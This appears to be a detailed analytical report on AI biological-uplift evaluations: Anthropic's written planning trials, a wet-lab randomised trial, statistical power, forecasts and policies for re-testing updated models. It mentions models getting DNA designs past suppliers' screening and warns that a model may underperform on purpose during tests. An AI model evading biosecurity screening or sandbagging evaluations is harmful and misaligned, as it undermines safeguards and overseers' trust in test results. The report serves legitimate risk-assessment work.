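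Neither score is a suitable estimate of how experts would do with the model, because they may do much better with it than the model does alone. A developer concerned about experts needs to include them in a trial.

Confidence matters as well as accuracy, because an attacker who trusts a wrong answer could waste months on it. Novices who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time with models and about 35% of the time without them.

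### Anthropic's planning trials

In a 2025 trial, Anthropic tested whether people could draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon, rather than answer separate questions. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed no such trial for six other developers. The six included OpenAI, presumably because its GPT-4 trial predated the models under review.

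To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or biodefence, to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. They had 16 hours of working time. The rubric had 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic used a version of the model without trained refusals.

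| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Six more people had only the internet. Anthropic says the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than this group, but the card's written results don't give the internet group's average. The wiki page *Claude Mythos Preview* gives it as 11.6 critical failures. That page also gives 6.5 for Opus 4.6, where Anthropic gives 6.6, so its numbers need checking. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card, reports the average share of rubric points, which ranged from 0.27 for the internet group to 0.68 for the agent. The comparison with the internet group matters most in an uplift trial, so neither source should replace Anthropic's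 own figure for it.

The differences between models are also uncertain. People with Opus 4.5 made fewer critical mistakes than people with the newer Opus 4.6, perhaps because they could spread their hours over four days instead of three, or perhaps by chance. If scheduling or chance can shift the average by a whole mistake, the gap of 2.3 mistakes between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview may not be due entirely to the model.

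Nobody produced a complete protocol. The best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and all but two had at least four. Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 critical failures notable. If critical failures occurred independently and followed a Poisson distribution with average $m$, the chance of a protocol having none would be $e^{-m}$.

- At 6.6 failures, the chance is 0.14%.
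- At 4.3, it is 1.4%.
- At 1.8, it is 17%.

On this assumption, Mythos Preview made a flawless protocol ten times as likely as Opus 4.6 did, but still very unlikely. The results were less spread out than in a Poisson distribution, so the true chances may be even lower. The lack of a complete protocol from any of the 12 people is weaker evidence that success is unlikely, because it is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to $1-0.05^{1/12}$, or 22%, among people like them.

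The agent did about as well alone as the biologists did with it. So, unlike in many of Zhang and colleagues' tests, having a person use the model didn't lower performance much, but the biologists' training didn't raise it much either.

In another trial, ten biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial, but it is closer to expert red-teaming, because Anthropic describes no comparison group and relied on graders to judge how much the model had helped.

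### Later trials

In June 2026, Anthropic asked ten chemists to work separately on a novel chemical agent, seven with Mythos 5 and three with only the internet. It reported significant uplift for the group with the model. Groups this small can provide at most moderately strong evidence. Even if all seven chemists with the model scored higher than all three without it, a random split of the same ten people would produce that result once in 120 times. The 2026 guidelines recommend a threshold of one in 200 for new claims, which a test based on rankings could never meet with groups of this size.

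Anthropic's strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might substitute for rare experts came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists outscored all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Anthropic concluded that the model seemed to have removed the specialists' advantage. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

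When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialists did slightly better. Graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Both exercises are consistent with the model narrowing the gap between generalists and specialists, but neither included teams working without it. General microbiologists might have done nearly as well as specialists anyway. Organisers need to test both groups with and without the model to check whether it narrows the gap.

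Anthropic ran no trials with people for Claude Opus 5 in July because it judged that the model was no more capable than Mythos 5. The human tests of Mythos 5.1 in September were red-teaming and the crop exercise. Newer tests increasingly use skilled teams and difficult projects, which suits the CB-2 threshold but makes it harder to measure what the model adds.

### A good plan and a workable one

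Critics of written trials object that being able to write a plan for a weapon doesn't mean being able to make one. Anthropic largely concedes this, noting that the virus work would be difficult even for experts with a perfect protocol. The null result in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that better scores on computer tasks may not translate into better performance in the laboratory.

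Defenders can reply that a workable plan is still necessary. Let $P$ be the chance of writing a sound plan and $E$ the chance of successfully carrying one out. If an unsound plan always fails, the overall chance of success is $P\times E$. If a model raises $P$ from 5% to 40% while $E$ stays at 2%, the overall chance rises from 0.1% to 0.8%. The model has a real effect, but the 0.7-point gain in overall success is far smaller than the 35-point gain in planning. If people almost never write a sound plan even with the model, their overall chance stays close to zero however skilled they are in the laboratory.

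This reply works best for trials with poor results, but even there it doesn't account for troubleshooting. Someone at the bench can see that a step has failed, ask the model why and revise the plan, which a participant with 16 hours and no laboratory can't do. A team that can find four critical failures in a plan might be able to repair it, even if a novice couldn't. Organisers could test some of this without a laboratory by telling participants which step had failed, as they would learn from an experiment, and grading both the original and revised plans.

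## Testing people with and without a model in a laboratory

A laboratory trial lets participants troubleshoot, which written trials do not. Hong and colleagues described their trial, run by the non-profit Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as the largest public trial of its kind. On the main measure, novices with models did slightly worse than novices without them, although some of the same models had already outscored virologists on written troubleshooting questions.

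### How the trial worked

The organisers recruited people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. They were therefore fairly similar to the people described in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, who have basic technical backgrounds. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

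Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks were handling tiny volumes of liquid (micropipetting), keeping human cells alive (cell culture), assembling DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the core sequence, which stands in for the essential steps of rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers stated the goal of each task but not the method. Participants had to find a protocol, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

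Firewalls blocked AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search engines. Neither group could email anyone or post questions online. Four people in the internet group later admitted to using AI tools occasionally, but excluding those four from the analysis didn't change the conclusions.

The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. This mattered because Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for virus production after the trial had ended. They did so before learning who had used a model, so they could not have chosen it to favour either group.

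### What happened

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With models (77 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 4.2 points |
| Cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 13.6 points |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | −2.8 points |
| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 6.3 points |
| RNA measurement | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 3.8 points |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | −1.4 points |

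None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in their favour about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was 17 points and was significant. That is suggestive, but Hong and colleagues tested four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If models had no effect, four independent tests at the 5% level would have a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

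Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the 14 people with models who produced virus had completed two of the three core tasks. Four of them also succeeded at cloning, compared with five of the nine people in the internet group who produced virus. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but the model group seems to have lost its lead at cloning.

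Hong and colleagues also counted how far people got within each task. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, all except the last step of cloning, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the model group. (Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17 steps, presumably because it divides the tasks differently.) This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a few extra people who get started can put one group ahead at every step. The count also depends on how the tasks are divided into steps. On the milestone that the organisers had set in advance for virus production, the groups did about equally well, at 13.0% with models and 13.2% without.

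A later statistical analysis combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that models make a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a "typical" task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). It is above one, even though fewer people completed the sequence with models than without, because the analysis assumes that models affect the different tasks to a related degree. The better results in cell culture and virus production therefore raise the estimate for the whole sequence. The assumption of related effects is reasonable, but models may affect cloning differently, and Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. A small benefit looks more likely than none, but the evidence is not strong.

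### How large an effect the trial could find

Suppose the true success rates are $p_1$ without a model and $p_2$ with one. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, a trial needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

people in each group. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. With $p_1$ at 6%, the numbers are as follows.

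| Success rate with a model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 9% | About 1,200 |
| 12% | About 350 |
| 21% | About 78 |
| 27% | About 45 |

The trial was therefore about the right size to detect a rise of 15 percentage points, but far too small to detect a doubling. The organisers tested only for a benefit, which requires about a fifth fewer people, but this makes little difference to these conclusions.

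From pilot simulations, the organisers expected 18.8% of people to finish the core sequence without models and 40.4% with them. With 75 people per group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, which left the trial underpowered. Given the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12.4%.

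Power describes what a trial was likely to find before anyone ran it. The confidence interval shows what the actual result rules out. It runs from 9.9 points worse with models to 6.9 points better, so a rise of 15 points is well outside it. Four of the 77 people in the model group succeeded, which means the true success rate for people like them, in these conditions, was probably between 2% and 13%. If it had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million.

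The result is still compatible with a rise in the success rate from 4% to 8%, which would mean 40 more successes among a thousand novices. It is also compatible with models making people slightly worse. It shows that mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent in eight weeks, but it does not show that models don't help novices.

A trial needs fewer people to detect a small relative gain when the task is easier. If models make people 25% more likely to succeed, a trial would need about 190 people per group to detect this on a task that 55% can do unaided, as with cell culture, but about 4,400 per group on one that only 6% can do. This is a good argument for measuring individual steps as well as the whole sequence. However, an attacker needs to complete the whole sequence, and help with the easy steps may matter little if nobody gets past the hard ones.

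### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts for the core sequence in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With models |
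|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most respondents expected models to help much more than they did. The virologists' biggest mistake was to expect nearly a third of beginners to succeed with only the internet and no model, which suggests that they had forgotten how hard the work is to learn. However, the groups of forecasters were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

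After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change is reasonable, because the forecast covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and the trial tested only one kind of user with one year's models. When the researchers asked people to imagine a future trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, the median forecast was 0.7%. So forecasters thought even a fivefold increase in laboratory success would only roughly double the risk of an outbreak.

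METR argues that the trial was also useful because it established how well novices do without AI, which people had disagreed about. This baseline will make it easier to interpret a gain of, say, 15 points in a later trial.

### Why high scores did not carry over

Models helped novices a lot in the computer trial by Zhang and colleagues, especially at designing DNA fragments. The laboratory cloning task began with a similar problem, choosing suitable fragments and a way to join them, but participants with models did no better on the task as a whole than those without. The two trials differed in many ways, and the participants in the computer trial could program. Still, the contrast makes it worth checking whether the laboratory participants failed during the bench work or before they started it.

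The usual explanation is that laboratory work requires hands-on skill. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone else and failing under supervision. Even pipetting depends on the liquid, the speed and the room's temperature, and students sometimes need 50 or more attempts. A chatbot cannot physically guide their hands. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This fits the explanation, since a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

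Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that people use “tacit knowledge” for skills that differ greatly in how hard they are to acquire. They estimate that someone can learn manual techniques such as pipetting within weeks without supervision and learn to run a whole protocol in weeks to months, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They also argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

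The trial partly supports both sides. Over three-quarters of the internet group passed the pipetting test, and over half succeeded at cell culture, which the organisers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. So some hands-on skills are easier to pick up than sceptics assume. But very few people completed the later tasks, and the results table alone can't show whether they failed because of poor technique or poor planning.

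Transcripts and notebooks can help with that. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, published in November 2026, of how people with models approached the cloning task. The original study had recorded 56 of these people as requesting the right DNA fragments. Since only 12 went on to succeed, it looked as though most had failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. The new analysis looked at what each person used in their last attempt. The 77 people divide up like this:

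- 17 never requested any materials.
- 27 used the wrong fragments.
- 4 used the right fragments but the wrong method.
- 17 had a workable plan but failed to carry it out.
- 12 succeeded.

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 41% succeeded, compared with 21% of the 56 people the original study counted. More people failed because of a bad plan than failed at the bench with a good one. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

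The 41% success rate is probably too optimistic for everyone else, because people who arrived at a workable plan may have been more careful or more able, and so better at lab work too. If all 60 people who requested materials had had a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the cloning task, or 32% of the group. Even then, no more than 14 could have finished the core sequence, because only 14 produced virus. Better advice on cloning could therefore have raised the main result from 5% to 18% at most.

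These counts also cover only the people with models. They show why many of those people failed, but they can't show whether the models made them more likely to choose wrongly than the internet would have.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope much better with poorly written prompts. The trial's result therefore looks out of date as a guide to how much today's models help with cloning. The analysis doesn't show how many more people would succeed, because it didn't test the better advice in a laboratory, and because a participant who got a correct answer at the start would have asked different questions afterwards.

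Weak prompting is a third explanation, and it overlaps with wrong advice because a vague question makes a wrong answer more likely. People with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but this varied greatly, and some barely used the models. About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells or the result could have helped a model diagnose the problem. The true share may be lower, because the figure doesn't count images uploaded to Claude, whose records lacked the uploaded files.

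It isn't clear that heavier use of the models would have helped. Neither how much participants used the models nor how many images they uploaded predicted success at cell culture. But the estimates were imprecise, and participants who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide any benefit. A better test would randomly assign some participants to practice with the models for several weeks before the trial and compare them with participants who had only the four-hour course. If the trained group did much better, the original trial would have underestimated what a determined novice could get from the same models.

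People also ran out of time. They had thirty-nine four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, which is about four working weeks. By Jia and colleagues' estimates, that is enough to learn manual techniques but may not be enough to become reliable at a long protocol. Half of the people with models had succeeded at cell culture by day 31, while the internet group reached that point on day 45, about a week before the end. Anyone who succeeded late had little time left for virus production.

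Benchmarks may also be misleading, because they present problems more neatly than a laboratory does. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, notes that existing benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas real work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Its new benchmark tests whether models can interpret raw data from 100 routine tasks. A high score on it would be better evidence of useful help than a high score on tidy questions, though a competent person would still have collected the data.

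Wrong advice is the best-supported explanation for the cloning results, because researchers could check people's notebooks against a known answer. It is much less clear why so few people produced virus. Lack of time and lack of hands-on skill seem the most likely reasons, but researchers can't separate their effects without a longer trial.

### Two studies that answer different questions

The 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested a much simpler claim. About ten beginners tried a short exercise with a common laboratory bacterium, using either a reasoning model or the internet alone. The pilot could show whether such a study was workable and how beginners behaved when they had a model, but it was far too small to measure the model's effect. If each group had five people, the difference would be statistically significant only if at least four more people succeeded in one group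 than in the other. A model that raised the success rate from 20% to 60% would usually go undetected.

In December 2025 OpenAI published a study with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio that used trained scientists instead of novices. GPT-5 proposed changes to a cloning protocol, scientists tried them in the laboratory, and GPT-5 used the results to propose more. OpenAI reported that the best version was 79 times as efficient as the standard one. This is evidence that a model can improve a method when skilled people carry out its suggestions. But the study compared protocols, not scientists with and without the model, so it can't show how much better the scientists did than they would have alone. It also doesn't show whether a novice could have followed the improved protocol.

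The three studies are therefore consistent, because a model can give an expert a better protocol without enabling a beginner to complete the ordinary one.

### How the conditions differ from an attacker's

Laboratory trials are more realistic than written ones, but organisers still have to simplify the work and keep people safe. Some of these choices change how many people succeed in both groups, while others change how much the model appears to help, which matters more for judging uplift. The table gives the likely direction of each effect, based on judgement because nobody has measured them.

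| Condition in the trial | Effect on the success rate | Effect on the model's apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The organisers supply the laboratory and materials | Too high | Probably too low |
| People do separate, simplified tasks | Too high | Unclear |
| The virus is harmless and easier to make | Too high | Unclear |
| Safety officers watch everyone | Slightly too high | Probably little |
| Nobody may ask another person for help | Too low | Probably too high |
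| Work stops after 156 hours | Too low | Probably too low |
| The models have no safety classifiers | Too high for public users | Too high for public users |
| All participants are novices working alone | Too low for experts and teams | Unknown for experts and teams |

The trial's most important limitation may be that the organisers supplied the laboratory. If a novice had a one in ten chance of obtaining everything they provided, a 6% success rate at the bench would become 0.6% overall. A model that doubled the chance of obtaining those supplies would double the overall chance of success, but this trial would have shown no effect.

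The ban on asking for help should have had the opposite effect, making the model look more valuable than it would be to someone with other sources of advice. A real beginner might have a friend with a biology degree or could post a question on a forum, but participants without a model had nobody to explain why their cells were dying. The model group still did no better on the main measure, which makes the null result a little more convincing.

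A longer trial could favour either group. At cell culture, the internet group might catch up with more time. At the later tasks, more of the model group had got partway, so extra weeks might help that group more. The second effect seems more relevant to the core sequence, because the later tasks stopped most people from finishing it. The organisers also banned people from studying the tasks outside the sessions, whereas an attacker could spend every evening asking a model questions.

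Safety supervision probably had little effect on the comparison, because both groups had safety officers and the officers gave no technical help. The officers may have prevented some accidents that would have ended a real attempt early. Organisers can't make the supervision more realistic without putting people at risk, so they should simply report it.

Active Site says the harmless virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza, so the success rates are probably higher than they would be for a dangerous virus. But a harder project also gives a model more opportunities to help and to give bad advice, so it is unclear whether a model would make more or less difference with a dangerous virus. The same uncertainty applies to the simplified cloning task.

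Motivation could also matter. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol, but 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the analysis counted them as failures. This is the right way to measure the effect of offering someone a model, but it underestimates what a person who refuses to give up could do.

### Newer models and more skilled participants

Parry and colleagues also asked for forecasts of a repeat trial with the same design. After seeing the 2025 result, the median respondent expected 7% of the model group to finish the core sequence in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These are small increases from 5%, and they may be too low if newer models have stopped giving the wrong advice about cloning.

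To detect the forecast difference between 6% without models and 11% with them, a repeat trial would need about 480 people per group. With 77 per group, as before, it would have only about a one in five chance of finding a significant difference if the forecasters are right. It would probably find "no significant difference" again, and readers may wrongly conclude that nothing has changed since 2025. The organisers could recruit more people, give them more time so that more of them finish, or choose the furthest step reached as the main measure. They should make that choice in advance.

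Trials with experts would fill a different gap, as the best models are now closer to the thresholds that concern skilled teams. METR explains that these trials are harder to run because experts are more difficult to recruit, success at novel research has no agreed definition, and the work needs stricter oversight. Experts also differ from each other much more than novices do.

One way to deal with these differences is to have each expert alternate between working with and without a model. For a graded outcome, such as the quality of a result on a ten-point scale, this requires $(1-\rho)/2$ times as many people as using two separate groups, where $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's results on different tasks. With a correlation of 0.7, 15 experts would provide as much information as 100 experts divided into two groups. The tasks would have to be equally difficult, or the organisers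 would have to vary which tasks each person did with the model.

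## Deciding whether an updated model needs new tests

A laboratory trial takes too long to repeat every time a developer updates a model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running these large studies periodically to measure the risk from AI models in general, then comparing particular models with those in the study. For most updates, the developer has to decide whether the old results still hold or something has changed enough to need new tests.

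### Changes that can matter

An update can change what a model can do in biology or how many people can use that ability. Developers miss many of these changes if they choose which models to test by the amount of computing used in training, as some partly do, or if they test only when a model gets a new name.

| Change | What it can alter | Does a rule based on training compute catch it? | Does a rule based on names catch it? |
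|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | Almost any ability | Yes, if the model is large enough | Usually |
| Further training | Particular skills, and willingness to answer | Only if the training is extensive | Only if the developer renames the model |
| New tools | Which tasks the model can finish | No | Usually not |
| Larger computing budget for each task | How long the model can work and how often it can try | No | Only if the developer sells it as a separate product |
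| Altered safeguards | How much of the ability users can reach | No | Usually not |
| Wider group of users | Who gets the ability | No | No |

The GPT-Rosalind-5.5 release combined further training, fewer refusals and a narrower group of users. OpenAI relied partly on its earlier assessment of GPT-5.5 for this release.

A compute rule can also miss a small new model. The Frontier Model Forum says that models below a compute cut-off can skip assessment unless they have specialised abilities, and gives models trained mainly on biological sequence data as an example. Such a model might design proteins well but be useless at everything else, so its size and general test scores would both be misleading.

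One of Anthropic's tests shows that a model's results can improve without further training. The model studies measurements of some RNA sequences, predicts how well others will perform, and designs better ones. It normally has two hours to work and one million tokens (the units of text that models process). In a second version, it gets 24 hours, two million tokens and the reports from eight earlier attempts by Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did better on every measure in the second version. The test can't show how much of the gain came from the extra time and how much from the reports, but a determined user could supply both.

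Whether a new feature needs testing depends on what it adds for an attacker. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a new modality (a new kind of input or output) that helps with wet-lab work could justify a thorough assessment even if the model scores below the frontier on general benchmarks. Basic computer use or the ability to read longer documents might not, if an attacker could already achieve as much by other means.

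Extra resources can even lower a score. In another test, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted which altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell would assemble correctly. Anthropic found that it did slightly worse when it could train its own prediction software on public data than when it only reasoned about the problem. Testers who add a tool should therefore also run the test without it and use the better result, since a user can ignore a tool that doesn't help.

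The changes in the last two rows of the table don't affect the model's ability but can still increase the risk. If a model gives each user half as much help as its predecessor but reaches ten times as many similar users, it adds five times as much risk in total.

### Comparing a new model with an old one

To avoid repeating every test, developers usually do a relative capability assessment, which compares the new model with one whose risk they have already accepted. The new model has to be weaker, or about as capable with similar safeguards. Developers compare scores on biology benchmarks and on broader tests of science and reasoning, because general ability tends to predict performance in specialised fields. The prediction can fail when a model improves in one narrow area, so the Frontier Model Forum also wants experts to look for such improvements. Developers may start with part of a benchmark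 and run the rest if the first results come close to a level of concern.

The comparison is fair only if both models are tested in the same way. The forum recommends using the same prompting methods, comparing models at similar stages of development and running each test several times with varied wording. Testers should also check whether a model was trained on the answers, refused some of the questions or deliberately did badly. An unexpectedly low score may call for more testing, because the set-up could be broken or the model could be underperforming on purpose.

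How much a higher score matters depends on how close the model is to a capability threshold. The forum thinks a modest gain may be acceptable without deeper testing if the model is far below the threshold, because even a large measurement error would not put it close. A small gain could be important if the model is near the threshold. Many developers may also decide in advance that a certain size of improvement, or a certain length of time, will lead to a fuller assessment wherever the model stands. The forum would rather developers test too many models than too few.

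A lower score justifies lighter testing only if the old assessment covered the ways people will use the new model. The score is weak evidence if the new model has tools that the old one lacked, or if the benchmark is so easy that both models score near the top. Users may also combine models with different strengths, which the forum lists as a risk that tests of single models can miss.

### Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5

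Anthropic relied on this kind of comparison for Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026, and Claude Sonnet 5, released on 30 June. It judged that neither model advanced its frontier, so it ran only automated biological tests, without expert red-teaming or trials with people.

The reference model for Opus 4.8 was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had assessed with its full set of methods and found to be below its CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic gave both new models the same five kinds of test. The first three concern known weapons, and the last two concern novel ones.

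| Test | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks (end-to-end scores) | 0.77 and 0.89 | 0.79 and above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 47% | 45% | 57% |
| Getting DNA designs past suppliers' checks | 7 of 10 pathogens | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| RNA design (score of the best sequence) | 10.1 | Similar to Opus 4.7 | 11.2 |
| Predicting whether a viral shell assembles, by reasoning alone | 0.80 | Higher than Opus 4.8 | 0.84 |

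The score in the last row is the chance that the model ranks a shell that assembles above one that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

Anthropic's full list for Opus 4.8 gives 21 scores for these tests. Opus 4.8 scored lower than Mythos Preview on 16, the same on three and higher on two. It also scored lower on seven of nine general life-science tests. If Anthropic used all 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, the ten-point gap on that test is more than twice the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The overall judgement that Opus 4.8 was the weaker model looks well supported.

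Anthropic explained the two exceptions. It attributes Mythos Preview's zero on the DNA test mainly to the test's grading software, which penalised a reasonable approach. It also says it does not use this test to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, so a low score offers little reassurance and a high one would not lead to any action. Anthropic prioritised developing better tests for CB-2 because new models at its public frontier already get the CB-1 protections by default.

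The other exception was the RNA prediction task, where Opus 4.8 ranked the full set of sequences better than Mythos Preview did. Anthropic added a second analysis of only the highest-ranked sequences, reasoning that those are the ones people would make. Opus 4.8 did much worse than Mythos Preview on that analysis. The reasoning is sensible, but a developer that chooses its measures after seeing a surprising result can explain away almost any gain. The new measure will be more convincing in later comparisons because Anthropic has publicly committed to it.

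Refusals are another possible problem. According to the Opus 4.8 system card, results come from the final model with its safeguards unless otherwise specified, and the biological section names no exception. If Opus 4.8 refused more often than Mythos Preview, some of the difference in their scores could reflect willingness rather than ability. Anthropic handled this better for Sonnet 5 by testing several snapshots, including one without safeguards, and reporting the highest score on each test.

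Opus 4.8 also reached more people than its reference model. Anthropic described it as its most capable generally available model, though Mythos Preview was more capable. For known weapons, Anthropic relied on filters and other safeguards to limit the danger. For novel weapons, it concluded that Opus 4.8 would give limited help to people who couldn't already develop them, but it was uncertain how much the model might speed up those who could. Comparing scores can't show how much that uncertainty matters once more people with that ability have access.

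Anthropic found Sonnet 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 and repeated the conclusion about novel weapons from the Opus 4.8 card, which had itself repeated the conclusion about Mythos Preview. Of the three models, only Mythos Preview was tested with people. If "comparable" allows each model to be slightly better than the previous one, the last model in a long series could be much better than the first.

There is no sign of that here. Sonnet 5 scored 12 points below Mythos Preview on the virology test, and Anthropic also judged it inferior to Claude Mythos 5, which had been tested with people more recently. Comparing Sonnet 5 directly with either Mythos model would have supported the conclusion better than its similarity to Opus 4.8.

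The long virology task shows why testers shouldn't draw strong conclusions from small shortfalls. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable, and Sonnet 5 scored 0.79. Some of its answers skipped small steps that earned credit, and limits on outside databases made a few subtasks impossible. Anthropic did not treat the result as evidence of lower ability, and still applied the stronger protections.

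### Small gains that add up

Suppose a developer fully assesses a model that scores 50% on a benchmark and plans another full assessment after a gain of 10 points. Each update then adds 3 points.

| Model | Score | Gain over its predecessor | Gain over the last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | – | – |
| First update | 53% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Second update | 56% | 3 points | 6 points |
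| Third update | 59% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Fourth update | 62% | 3 points | 12 points |

The developer will run a full assessment at the fourth update if it compares each model with the last fully assessed model, but it will never run one if it compares each model with its predecessor, however long the series continues.

The reference score should change only after another full assessment. If the developer runs a few automated tests on the third update and then measures later gains from its score of 59%, the fourth update counts as a gain of 3 points, even though nobody has learned whether the model can now help someone do something that the original could not.

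Measurement error makes the rule less precise than it appears in the table. With 322 questions and independent errors, the difference between two scores has a standard error of nearly four points. The fourth update's true gain of 12 points would have about a 30% chance of being measured as less than 10, and the third update's true gain of 9 points would have about a 40% chance of being measured as 10 or more. Since missing a gain is worse than running an unnecessary assessment, a developer worried about a 10-point gain should set the trigger lower, perhaps at six or seven points.

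A trigger set in percentage points also stops working as scores approach 100%. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview both got full marks on one part of a long virology task, so no later model can score higher there. Basing the trigger on the fall in errors postpones the problem, because a rise from 92% to 96% is only four points but halves the errors, though the developer still needs a harder test once a model makes no errors.

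### What policies and laws require

Anthropic used to have a rule for accumulated change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable than the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment". A model met that description after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (which counts better training methods as well as more computing) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation. If each update had multiplied effective compute by 1.5, the total would have been 3.4 times the original after three updates and 5.1 times after four, so the fourth would have required a comprehensive assessment.

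The current rule is looser. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires the company to publish a risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all models "for which we have publicly analyzed risks". The company must also publish a Risk Report on its released models every three to six months. The policy sets no interval for the tests themselves and no numerical threshold for "significantly".

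An analysis in a system card counts as a public analysis, even if it rests only on automated tests. A lightly tested model can therefore raise the threshold for testing the next one, which would allow the gradual drift that the 2025 rule prevented. Anthropic avoided this with Opus 4.8 by comparing it with a fully assessed model, but the policy doesn't require such a comparison.

The policy also treats biology differently from other risks when a model stays inside the company. Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days if it determines that the model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. Greater biological ability does not trigger this requirement, so employees could use a model with much better biological skills for some time before any public analysis is due.

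OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also depends on judgement. The April 2025 version covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks existing safeguards don't address. This includes significant changes to how people can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it, and small updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The framework therefore covers some changes that a compute rule would miss.

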